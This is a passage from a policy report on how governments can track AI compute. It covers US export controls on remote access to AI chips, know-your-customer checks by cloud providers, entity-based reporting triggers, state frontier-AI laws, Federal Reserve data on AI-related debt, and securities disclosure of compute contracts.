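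Law firms disagree about whether to add together the computing power rented to different restricted customers. If a data centre rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, each receives about 7.9 million TPP and together they receive about 15.8 million. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as covering the access that restricted companies receive at a site, which suggests adding the two amounts. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track computing power per customer group, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes the point as unresolved. Counting customers separately makes sense if the aim is to limit what any one company can train, but only the combined figure matters if the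 aim is to limit China's total computing power.

A second control, in force since 2023, uses a percentage. BIS now interprets it to apply when a restricted company buys the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as insisting that the control always meant this. The two tests catch different cases. A Chinese company that rents 600 of a site's 1,000 H100s is below the new limit of 12 million TPP, but it uses 60% of the site, so the older control applies. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 of a site's 100,000 H100s uses only 10% of the site, but its 158 million TPP is far above the new limit.

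Neither control covers chips that stay in the United States. National Law Review notes that the new rule, as written, does not apply to a foreign company that rents chips in an American data centre.

The legal basis for controlling rentals abroad is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale, BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress to regulate cloud access. Congress has not passed the bill.

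### Parents and customers' customers

A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese under the rule, wherever it operates. BIS had already confirmed this approach for its older control in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The country of the ultimate parent's headquarters is fairly easy to check, but a company can change it by reorganising. BIS therefore expects customer checks to cover direct or indirect ownership and control as well. Suppose a Chinese company spins off its cloud business to a new Singapore parent but keeps a 40% stake and the right to choose the chief executive. A check of headquarters alone would miss the link to China that a check of control would find.

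The BIS licence requirement also covers a data centre whose customer is unrestricted but trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. The first two cases are fairly clear, since a Chinese company could otherwise hire a foreign intermediary to do its training. The third case is much broader. If a developer runs a model on 10,000 chips abroad for customers worldwide and one customer is Chinese, it is unclear whether all 10,000 chips count or only the small share that customer uses.

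### What a supplier has to know

The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction. In export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes. To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a supplier must obtain, and be able to give BIS, information about how the data centre checks who its customers are and who owns them (its know-your-customer, or KYC, checks).

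Suppose a server maker wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Japan. If the data centre's records show that it will rent 500 of them to Chinese-owned companies and has no other such customers, the sale doesn't need a licence under the new control. If it will rent them 800, the sale does need one. If the data centre won't or can't provide the information, BIS presumes the server maker knows of a prohibited use, and the server maker has to resolve the doubt before going ahead.

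This is stricter than the rule for cash. A bank has to combine two deposits only if it knows they are linked, while a chip supplier faces the consequences if it fails to find out. But the supplier relies on what the data centre tells it, and a data centre that wants the chips has a reason not to examine its customers too closely. Katten recommends that operators include audit rights and a ban on resale to restricted companies in their contracts.

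The duties continue after delivery. If a data centre later provides more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer and requires a licence, even if the chips never move. Whoever holds the chips is responsible, including an operator that had no part in importing them. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn their customers about this requirement in writing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects companies to find the rule onerous, partly because they will need a reliable way to measure TPP across all their customers.

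### What needs a licence and what needs a report

A licence requirement stops a transaction until the government approves it, while a reporting requirement lets the transaction go ahead and gives the government a record of it. The November rule contains both, and it also requires companies to keep some information that they send to BIS only on request.

| Situation | Duty | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
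| Supplier knows that chips will go to a foreign data centre providing over 12 million TPP to restricted companies | Licence | Supplier |
| Foreign data centre later starts providing that much | Licence | Data centre's owner or operator |
| Foreign data centre already provided a "significant volume" before the rule | Licence by 17 February 2027 | Data centre |
| Restricted companies use the computing power only for a commercial recommender system | Filing with BIS | Supplier |
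| Chips go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence | Supplier |
| The same, but the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States | Monthly report | Supplier |
| Chips go to most other allied countries, with no sign of restricted customers | KYC records and a written warning to the recipient | Supplier |

Data centres that already serve restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, so meeting the deadline depends partly on how quickly BIS decides their applications. BIS does not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it may be reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12 million TPP.

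Recommender systems rank or suggest products and content on sites such as online shops and social networks. To qualify for the exemption, they may not generate text, images, software or other new content. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP the customer receives and what checks the supplier made. The same chips could run a recommender one week and train a language model the next, so the exemption's effectiveness depends on how well someone can verify their use. It is also unclear how long the exemption lasts, because Katten found that the rule's introduction gives operators of such systems 90 days before they need a licence.

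The monthly reports are the closest thing in the rule to transaction reporting. The supplier files them, not the American company that receives the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the contents: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Reports are due on the first business day of the following month, and the first were due on 1 December 2026, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). BIS will learn of a shipment within about a month, compared with up to three months under the quarterly schedule it proposed in 2024.

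Because these reports depend on the destination and the recipient's headquarters rather than the size of a deal, BIS can add up linked deals itself. If an American cloud company used four subsidiaries to bring 500 H100s a month into Malaysia, no single report would stand out, but each would name the same ultimate parent. After a year, BIS could see that the group had installed 6,000 chips. However, the same company could build in Germany or Texas without any report, and the American sites for Anthropic's June 2026 chip lease don't require one either. The reports are useful for finding smuggled chips in five countries, but they don't give the government a list of who can train frontier models.

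### Consequences for lenders

The rule places duties on companies that supply or hold the chips, so a bank that only lends money doesn't have to report anything, but it has a financial reason to ask who will use a data centre. If a project depends on a Chinese customer and BIS refuses a licence, the borrower loses rent and the chips may lose value as collateral. Dechert advises lenders to examine how much a project depends on particular customers and to secure the right to information when customers, owners or uses change. Katten suggests making export violations an event of default and considering whether to describe the rule in the offering documents for bonds backed by data centres.

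A lender could also become directly responsible if it took over the chips after a default, since the requirement applies to anyone in possession of them. For example, if Broadcom had Anthropic's racks sold to a foreign data centre, the seller would have to ask the same questions about the new owner's customers as in a first sale of chips. Lenders that follow the law firms' advice will have much better records of who uses the computing power they finance, but the rule doesn't require them to send those records to the government.

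### Customer checks by cloud companies

In 2023, well before the November rule, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposed that cloud companies check their own customers. The companies would verify customers who used more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. The government would work with the industry to set the threshold and adjust it over time, so that it covered frontier developers but not ordinary users. Egan and Heim also pointed out that a cloud company can cut off a customer's access at any time, which a chip seller can't do after delivery.

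Commerce proposed its own cloud rule in January 2024. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. The basis for these checks was a January 2021 executive order on malicious use of American cloud services. The proposal also included a duty to report foreign customers' large training runs, which Executive Order 14110 had called for. Only this duty depended on the size of the work. Commerce had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports but left the 2021 order in place.

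The three schemes would give a government different information. Egan and Heim's would identify large customers of any nationality, while the 2024 proposal covered only foreign ones. The November rule identifies customers with links to restricted countries and mostly leaves the information with suppliers and data centres. BIS has used a similar check for chips it allows into China. Conditions in the Federal Register require the recipient to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

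Egan and Heim's version is the best fit for early notice of frontier training, because the cloud company knows both the customer and the amount of computing power. But each cloud company sees only its own contracts. A lab that rents from Google, Amazon and SpaceX appears as a separate customer in each company's records, so someone in government has to receive and combine the reports. A common identifier for each ultimate parent company would make that much easier.

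### Site records, ownership registries and purchase audits

Malaysia plans to collect information from the sites instead. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Each figure can be checked against the other. If each installed H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 10,000 of them running at full power would draw 14 megawatts. A site that had imported that many but drew only 3 megawatts would have most of its chips idle, in storage or somewhere else. A site that drew far more power than its imports could explain might have undeclared chips or a lot of other equipment. From these figures, Malaysia would know how much computing power a site had but not who was using it.

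Rahman (May 2026) finds that training spread over many small sites can escape limits that apply to each site separately. One remedy is an ownership registry, which would let a regulator connect the companies behind separate sites and contracts. A 2021 US law created a national registry and required most small companies to name anyone who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, including the project companies that would matter most for this purpose.

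Even a complete registry needs a rule for adding up partial stakes. BIS issued one in September 2025 for companies on its restricted lists. The Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company owned 50% or more, "individually or in aggregate", by listed companies, as quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Expands List-Based Controls Through Implementation Of "50 Percent Rule"* (2025). If one listed company owns 30% of a foreign data centre company and another owns 25%, their combined 55% stake brings it under the same restrictions. The United States suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *BIS's 50% Affiliates Rule* (2025). BIS later extended the suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026).

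Counting by ownership can also identify the wrong company. Meta will lease the whole Hyperion campus but owns only 20% of the Hyperion joint venture, which is below both the 25% and 50% thresholds. In Anthropic's June deal, even a perfect registry would link the chip-owning vehicle to Apollo's Atlas SP Partners and not to Anthropic, which has the use of the chips. An aggregation rule meant to identify who can train models should therefore count computing power towards both its owner and the company with the right to use it. The November rule does this for restricted companies, since it covers computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" them.

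An auditor checking purchases could start by comparing the sellers' lists of chips delivered to each member of a corporate group with customs records and a count of the chips at the group's sites. If sellers delivered 12,000 chips to five subsidiaries and the sites held only 9,000, the group would have to account for the other 3,000. The group's consolidated accounts would help because they combine the subsidiaries' spending. But they would not include the chips that AI XPV Platform bought for Anthropic, which an auditor would have to find through the lease.

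## Choosing the largest companies instead of the largest deals

A government can select companies instead of looking for links between individual contracts, as it would under an aggregation rule. Under this entity-based trigger, it chooses companies by a characteristic such as revenue, research spending, computing power owned or total borrowing, and each must report all its relevant deals. A chosen company can't avoid reporting a $260 million order by splitting it into four contracts, because it must report all four.

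Which companies end up on the list depends on the characteristic used to choose them. Revenue is easy to check when a company publishes its accounts, but a supermarket chain has more revenue than most AI labs. Research spending is closer to what a government wants to know, though companies have some freedom to decide what counts as research. A test based on ownership of computing power would select SpaceX for the chips that Anthropic rents from it. A test based on borrowing would select companies whose failure would hurt lenders, but miss companies that pay cash.

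A list also needs a cutoff. If the cutoff is a fixed amount, each company can work out for itself whether it qualifies, but the list grows as spending on AI rises. If the government selects the ten largest companies instead, the list stays the same length, but a private company can't know whether it is in the top ten until the government tells it.

### The case for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, makes the most developed argument for this kind of trigger. It argues that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose models in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The paper takes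 no position on what these companies should have to do, so reporting compute deals is only one possible duty.

Ball and Ramakrishnan base much of their case on the weaknesses of training compute as a trigger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that reasons at length before it answers, outperformed many frontier models in maths and coding, yet almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Legislators would also have to settle several questions before anyone could apply a compute threshold, such as whether lost work counts when a training run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, and when training ends if a model keeps learning after release. Different states could answer these questions differently, and a developer could adjust its methods to stay just below the threshold.

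A trigger based on dangerous abilities would avoid these questions but give developers a reason not to look for such abilities. Some risks also don't come from any one model. A thief might steal a secret training method from a careless developer, or a developer might run dozens of small models together as one powerful system. A law that regulates each model separately would not address either risk.

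Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American regulators supervise a bank as a whole, and set many requirements by its size, because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They approve drugs one at a time, which works because a drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory. Companies at the frontier also change more slowly than their models, and legislators without technical training can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. If the cutoff is high enough, start-ups have no paperwork and the government can concentrate its few experts on the five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan count at the frontier.

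Some of these arguments also apply to transactions. The form of a deal can change even faster than a model can. Within a few months in 2026, Anthropic obtained chips through cloud contracts, a lease from a new vehicle and another lease with a narrower guarantee. A rule written for one of these forms would miss the others, but Anthropic would stay on a list of large developers whichever form it chose. The argument about stolen secrets doesn't apply to transactions, because no purchase record would reveal a stolen secret.

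A $1 billion cutoff is also high compared with the cost of a single training run. At the prices in the earlier example, renting chips for 10^26 operations costs $125 million. A lab could stay off the list while spending $250 million a year on staff and $750 million on chips, which is enough for six such runs. Anthropic spends far more than the cutoff.

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says one advantage of training compute is that it relates directly to hardware. This matters for reporting deals because a chip seller can calculate how much computing power it has sold but can't see its customer's research budget. Compute records can also help a government draw up its list. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that regulators can tell which companies are scaling up by tracking their compute and energy use, as long as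 progress depends mainly on scale.

### What three states require

Three US states had enacted frontier safety laws by August 2026, according to the policy group ARI (2026): California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The laws centre on safety frameworks, in which a developer describes how it assesses and manages the most serious risks of its models.

SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls or that share an owner with it. All frontier developers must publish basic information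 about a new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Only the large ones must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models, and it gave them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Later amendments kept this deadline but replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. The original test would have covered an investor-funded lab that spent $300 million on training compute and had sales of $50 million, but the revenue test does not.

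Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a company to report chip purchases, cloud contracts or loans. Like Illinois's SB 315, they address the safety of models rather than how developers pay for computing power. Under SB 53, California may learn of a dangerous malfunction within 15 days, but the same company would not have to disclose that it had signed a $100 billion cloud contract.

A state could attach such a duty to its existing definitions, but companies would meet those definitions late. A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 only when it starts a large training run, and by then it has already bought or rented the chips. The revenue test adds more delay because it uses the previous year's figures. These definitions would therefore work well for an established lab's next purchases but not for a new lab's first ones.

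### The Federal Reserve's list of seven

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, used a company list for another purpose in its Financial Stability Report of 13 November 2026, which was to learn how the companies building data centres were paying for them and who might lose money if demand for AI fell short of expectations. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, notes that none of the five previous editions had a section on the subject.

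The seven companies were Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The Fed added up three kinds of commitment for them: debt on their balance sheets, leases signed but not yet begun, and guarantees combined with contract commitments. The contract commitments included take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays for a minimum amount whether or not it uses it. The Fed also measured other companies' borrowing for advanced computing and the exposure of large banks.

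| What the Fed measured | Amount | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| Debt on balance sheets | About $800 billion | The seven companies |
| Leases not yet begun | About $1 trillion | The seven companies |
| Guarantees and contract commitments | More than $2 trillion | The seven companies |
| New debt for advanced computing, 2026 to October | More than $680 billion | All borrowers in the deals counted |
| Public debt outstanding for advanced computing | More than $1.1 trillion | All borrowers in the deals counted |
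| Bank exposure | Close to $1 trillion | The largest US bank holding companies |

Accounts of the report differ on some of these amounts. In a speech on 16 November, quoted in Richter (2026), Fed Governor Michael Barr said that the seven companies' debt "is expected to exceed $800 billion before year's end". EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) says the debt had already exceeded that amount by the second quarter. Barr is the better authority on the Fed's figure. Lichtenberg puts the leases at more than $1 trillion, while Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) says they were approaching that amount.

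A larger discrepancy is over what the $3 trillion figure covers. Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, reports for Reuters that debt, guarantees and future leases together could exceed $3 trillion. Barr applied the figure to the obligations other than debt. His version fits the components better, because about $1 trillion of leases and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contracts add up to roughly $3 trillion without any debt.

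For the bond figures, the Fed instead counted deals by their purpose, whoever the borrower was. By October, new debt for advanced computing was about five times the $130 billion total for 2023, and its share of investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies had risen from under 6% to about 31%. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the Fed included public deals and private securities sold under Rule 144A, which lets large institutions trade them among themselves. It left out private placements under Section 4(a)(2), in which a company sells securities directly to a few investors. So $5 billion borrowed directly from three insurers would not count, even though a Rule 144A bond of the same size would. The Fed acknowledged that private credit makes the full total hard to measure.

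The bank figure is also broad, covering exposure to large technology firms, data-centre developers, special-purpose entities, private-credit vehicles and utilities. A bank loan to a private-credit fund may be several steps away from any AI chip, so the $1 trillion is an upper limit on what banks have at stake in AI, not the amount they have lent for it.

### Why the obligations can't be added to the debt

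*Will the US’s gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (The Irish Times, 2026) apparently gets its $3.8 trillion by adding $800 billion of debt to $3 trillion of other obligations, which it calls "off-balance-sheet debt". The Fed warned that the two amounts are not directly comparable.

The first is interest. Suppose a company signs a 15-year lease at $1 billion a year. The Fed counts this as $15 billion, the undiscounted sum of the payments. But later payments are worth less today, and at an interest rate of 6% the whole lease is worth only about $9.7 billion now. If the company had instead borrowed $9.7 billion at 6% and repaid it in equal yearly instalments over 15 years, it would also have paid $15 billion in total, but its balance sheet would have shown the loan as $9.7 billion. The same payments therefore count for about 50% more as a future lease than as a loan.

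Guarantees also differ from debt in that the guarantor may never pay anything. If a company promises to cover up to $10 billion of losses on a data centre, the full $10 billion goes into the maximum. But if there is a 10% chance that it will have to pay, and it would then owe $4 billion, the expected cost is $400 million. Under its guarantees for Anthropic's chips, for example, Broadcom pays nothing as long as Anthropic pays its rent.

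Take-or-pay contracts also give the buyer something in return. A company that has promised to buy $5 billion of electricity over ten years can use that electricity to serve paying customers. It is in trouble only if it no longer needs the electricity and can't resell it.

Adding the obligations to the wider bond totals would count some money twice. Suppose a vehicle borrows $10 billion to build a data centre, and a technology company agrees to rent it for $15 billion over the life of the lease. The vehicle uses the rent to repay the loan. The two contracts add up to $25 billion, but the tenant will pay at most $15 billion.

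Supervisors still need a combined figure to know how much hyperscalers could have to pay in the worst case, as long as they don't treat it as what the companies owe today. EconoTimes reports that the Bank of England puts hyperscalers' total potential exposure, including debt and contractual commitments, at just over $4 trillion.

The obligations deserve attention even though they are not debt. Lichtenberg explains that companies with strong credit use them to support weaker borrowers without immediately affecting their own balance sheets. According to The Irish Times, the Fed thought the largest firms might absorb losses in a downturn and so protect the rest of the financial system, but might also have far more at stake than their balance sheets suggest. A regulator who tracked only these firms' loans would have missed the larger and faster-growing part of their commitments.

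### A credit list and a training list

The Fed's list of seven companies leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the best-known developers of frontier models. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft train large models themselves, but Broadcom, Nvidia and Oracle matter mainly for what they sell, rent out or guarantee. A government that used this list to find out who can train frontier models would examine Broadcom and miss OpenAI.

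The selection makes more sense for credit risk, because lenders to AI projects often rely on the seven companies rather than on the labs. Most of the lenders in Anthropic's June deal, for example, relied on Broadcom. But omitting the labs still leaves a gap. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments equals about 30% of the $3 trillion that the Fed counted for all seven companies, though the comparison is rough because the Fed's figures run only to the second quarter and the categories may not match exactly. Much of what Anthropic has promised to pay is income that Alphabet and Amazon expect to receive. If Anthropic couldn't pay, companies on the list would lose revenue but still be bound by their own leases and contracts.

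The seven companies' accounts give some indirect information about the labs. Barr counted more than $100 billion of investments by hyperscalers and chip makers in AI labs and cloud start-ups. He called this circular financing, because the start-ups use the money to buy chips or rent computing power from their investors. If listed companies had to report every large investment, guarantee and sale, a government would learn the names of many smaller companies that were about to obtain a lot of computing power. However, the Fed published only totals, and a total of $2 trillion doesn't show which lab will use which chips.

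### Who a company list misses

The most common objection to a list is that it relies on past figures. A lab that opens in January with $3 billion from investors could rent a large cluster by March, but it would have no revenue or research spending from the previous year. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly address this by counting planned spending. Their version would cover the new lab if it planned to spend more than $1 billion by December, but a government would have to learn of the plan from the lab itself. A revenue test is worse at covering new labs, because some may train models for years before they sell anything.

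A state-backed buyer, such as a ministry or a state research institute, may have no revenue in the ordinary sense and may not publish its research budget. If it is foreign, it can ignore another country's duty to report. It is easier to make the seller report, so a list that includes Nvidia and Broadcom would reveal some of these buyers. But if a buyer bought its servers from an intermediary, Nvidia's report would name only the intermediary.

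Separately owned vehicles can also keep deals off a list. A definition of affiliates based on control, like California's, would probably leave out AI XPV Platform, which owns the chips in Anthropic's June deal. It might also leave out the Hyperion venture, depending on what rights Meta has beyond its 20% stake. Defining a relevant deal to include leases, rights to use chips and guarantees, as well as purchases and loans, would fix this. Anthropic would then have to report its lease, and Meta its lease and guarantee, whoever owned the vehicle.

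Supporters of a list can also combine it with a size threshold, so that listed companies report every deal and other companies report only large ones. An example with five invented companies compares three rules. The first rule requires a report on any single deal above $100 million. The second requires companies that spent more than $1 billion on AI research last year to report all their deals. The third requires a report whenever either of the first two would.

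| Company | AI research last year | Deals this year | Deal threshold | Company list | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab | $4 billion | 20 cloud rentals of $60 million each; one $2.5 billion lease of the vehicle's chips | 1 report | 21 reports | 21 reports |
| New lab | None | One cloud rental of $400 million | 1 report | None | 1 report |
| State-backed institute | $300 million | 10 chip purchases of $80 million each | None | None | None |
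| Leasing vehicle | None | One chip purchase of $2 billion | 1 report | None | 1 report |
| Retailer | $50 million | One cloud rental of $150 million for its online shop | 1 report | None | 1 report |
| Total | | 34 deals | 4 reports | 21 reports | 24 reports |

The deal threshold does not cover the established lab's 20 rentals, which together cost $1.2 billion, enough to pay for more than nine training runs of 10^26 operations at the prices given earlier. The company list covers those rentals but not the new lab, which could afford three such runs. Under the list, the retailer also does not have to report its deal, which has nothing to do with training a model. Both rules reveal the vehicle's chips because the established lab must report leasing them, but the vehicle itself must report only under the deal threshold.

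Combining the rules still leaves out the state-backed institute. Its ten purchases total $800 million, enough to buy 16,000 H100s at $50,000 each and complete a run of 10^26 operations in about six months. A rule that adds up each buyer's deals over a year would catch the institute. It would also catch the established lab's 20 rentals, so with that rule the list is not strictly necessary in this example.

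Although the example doesn't show it, a list makes missing reports easier to notice. If a government applies only a deal threshold and hears nothing from a lab for six months, it can't tell whether the lab made no large deals or failed to report them. If the lab is on a list and must file every quarter, even when it has nothing to report, the government knows the day after the deadline that a report is missing. It can then ask the lab why and compare the answer with the records of the lab's chip sellers and cloud companies. The government gets no such warning about the institute or the new lab, so it relies more on the threshold and the aggregation rule for those two than for the established lab.

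## What companies must disclose to investors

US securities law requires companies with publicly traded shares to disclose what matters to their own investors, so one company may have to report a compute contract that another can leave out. The law sets no dollar or chip threshold for these deals and contains no list of AI companies. The filings are public, so governments can read them too.

### When a deal is material

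A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court set out this test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). In 1988, the Court added that for an uncertain event, such as a merger still under negotiation, companies should weigh how likely the event is and how much it would matter.

This test does not depend on computing power. Suppose a large technology company and a neocloud each agree to buy 100,000 H100s for $5 billion, assuming a price of $50,000 per installed chip. The fixed-asset figures (buildings, servers and other equipment) are also assumptions.

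| | Large technology company | Neocloud |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $400 billion | $5 billion |
| Contract as a share of revenue | 1.25% | 100% |
| Fixed assets | $300 billion | $10 billion |
| Contract as a share of fixed assets | 1.7% | 50% |

Either company could use its new chips to do 10^26 operations in about a month. The neocloud's investors need to know about the contract because the company could fail if it can't rent out the chips. For the large company, $5 billion is less than five days' revenue. It could sign such a contract every quarter and add 400,000 chips in a year without any single contract being obviously important to its investors.

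Accountants often use 5%, usually of profit, as a first test of whether an item is material. In 1999 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, accepted this as a first step but warned companies not to rely on it alone. In a bulletin on errors in accounts, they explained that a small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit or hides an illegal payment. By the same reasoning, a contract worth 1.25% of revenue could be material if it tied the company to a single supplier for years.

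The percentage also depends on which figures the company compares. If the large company earns $100 billion in profit, the contract equals 5% of that. If the company spreads the cost of the chips over five years, as is normal in accounting, the yearly cost is 1% of profit. Its lawyers can therefore argue in good faith for leaving the contract out.

### Reports within four business days

Listed US companies report important events on Form 8-K, normally within four business days. Item 1.01 of the September 2023 version of the SEC's *Form 8-K* covers any "material definitive agreement not made in the ordinary course of business". The company must give the date, the parties and the main terms. An SEC investor bulletin gives a five-year bank loan and a long-term lease as examples.

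The exception for ordinary business exempts many compute contracts from reporting. Cloud companies routinely buy chips and rent out computing power, so even a very large contract may be ordinary for them. However, the form refers to a list of contracts that don't count as ordinary. One is a contract on which the business substantially depends, such as an agreement to sell most of its output. Another is a contract to buy property or equipment for more than 15% of the company's fixed assets. The neocloud's purchase in the example is far above 15%, so the neocloud would have to report it. The large company would reach 15% only by spending $45 billion, enough for 900,000 H100s.

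A large buyer's contract can still become public when a smaller seller discloses it. In September 2025, the neocloud CoreWeave reported that Meta had committed to pay it up to $14.2 billion for computing power through 2031. That was more than seven times CoreWeave's 2024 revenue but less than 9% of Meta's. A month earlier, Reuters, citing an unnamed source, had reported a Meta cloud contract with Google worth more than $10 billion. Meta and Google are both so large that the contract did not clearly require a Form 8-K from either company.

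Item 2.03 covers new financial obligations, including long-term debt and leases. It has no ordinary-course exception for these, so a company must report a material lease even if it signs leases routinely. The duty begins when the agreement becomes enforceable, even if payment still depends on conditions. The filing can therefore reveal a data centre years before it opens.

Item 2.03 also covers guarantees and other off-balance-sheet obligations. A company must state the most it could have to pay, without subtracting anything it might recover by selling the collateral. Unlike Item 1.01, Item 2.03 does not specifically require the company to name the other parties. Broadcom's quarterly report likewise gave a maximum exposure for the June chip lease without naming Anthropic.

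Under Item 2.03's aggregation rule, a company that borrows in stages under one loan agreement must report once the unreported amounts are material in total. A neocloud that draws $50 million a month might leave out the first few draws but would have to report once the total became material. The rule applies to obligations under one facility or programme, so it would not obviously combine loans from unrelated lenders.

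### Customers, orders and purchase commitments

Quarterly and annual accounts contain less detail about individual deals, but they cover contracts that never appear on a Form 8-K. For example, US accounting rules require a company to disclose its revenue from any customer that provides at least 10% of the total. Customers under common control count as one, so a buyer can't avoid disclosure by using several subsidiaries.

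The company doesn't have to name the customer, though. Nvidia attributed 23% of its revenue in the quarter to July 2025 to "Customer A" and 16% to "Customer B". Its direct customers include server makers and distributors, so neither was necessarily the company that would use the chips. Because the 10% test is relative to revenue, a supplier with $300 billion of yearly revenue could leave out a customer that paid it $29 billion, enough for 580,000 H100s at the price in the example. Other SEC rules may lead a company to name a customer if losing it would seriously harm the business. CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus identified Microsoft as the source of 62% of its 2024 revenue.

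Suppliers also publish their remaining performance obligations, the revenue they expect from orders they have not yet delivered. If a cloud company's figure rises from $400 billion to $500 billion in a quarter when it delivers $20 billion of ordered work, its customers must have added about $120 billion of orders. A reader can see that demand is growing and roughly when the company expects to deliver, but not who placed the orders, which chips they will use or how much of the total is ordinary business software.

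Short contracts may be missing, because companies can leave out those with an original length of a year or less. The earlier example of a 90-day rental of 32,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations, might therefore never appear. If the customer can cancel without a penalty, a contract generally counts only up to the point where the customer could leave, so Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX may add much less to SpaceX's figure than their maximum value of $120.5 billion.

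Purchase commitments show the buyer's side of the same contracts. A listed company must describe its material cash needs under existing contracts and separate those due within 12 months from later ones. Until 2021, the SEC required a table of these obligations by type and due date. Companies now have more freedom in presenting them, but accounting rules still require yearly amounts for some long-term contracts that can't be cancelled. A total may combine chips with electricity and construction, so a sudden increase shows that a company is expanding but not necessarily that it has ordered chips.

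These commitments can give more than a year's notice of a lab's computing capacity. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic linked its higher revenue per dollar of compute in 2026 to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier. If other labs plan as early, a large new commitment in one year's accounts indicates how much computing power they may have the following year.

### Leases that have not begun

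A lease goes on the tenant's balance sheet when the landlord makes the building or equipment available, not when the tenant signs. Until then, the tenant describes significant leases in the notes to its accounts. For the 15-year lease in the earlier example, the notes might show the full $15 billion of rent during construction. Once the building opened, the balance sheet would show about $9.7 billion.

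Moody's counted $662 billion of these uncommenced leases at five hyperscalers in 2026. Meta later disclosed about $347 billion of future lease obligations on projects that had not begun, according to *The huge lurking leverage of AI hyperscalers* in The Business Times. Meta is presumably one of the five, so the two figures can't be added. Meta's figure equals 52% of Moody's total, which suggests that the total was soon out of date. The Federal Reserve's figure of about $1 trillion covers seven companies.

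Meta's $347 billion in lease commitments is almost 13 times the development cost of the Hyperion campus, so Meta has reserved a lot of capacity for later years. The total doesn't show how much is for buildings and how much is for equipment, or when each site will open. An investor can use it to estimate future rent, but a government that wants to know when Meta could start a larger training run needs to see the individual leases.

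Moody's regards these leases as liabilities that companies do not have to record yet, but Senator Elizabeth Warren and colleagues called such structures concealment in a January 2026 letter.

Moody's is right about the timing of ordinary rent, but Meta might never record most of its 16-year guarantee to the Hyperion investors as debt. Meta's initial lease there lasts four years. Under the accounting rules, a tenant counts the rent for later years only if it is reasonably certain to stay, and counts a residual value guarantee only to the extent that it will probably have to pay. If the rent were $2 billion a year, Meta might record less than $8 billion of debt for a campus that cost $27 billion to develop.

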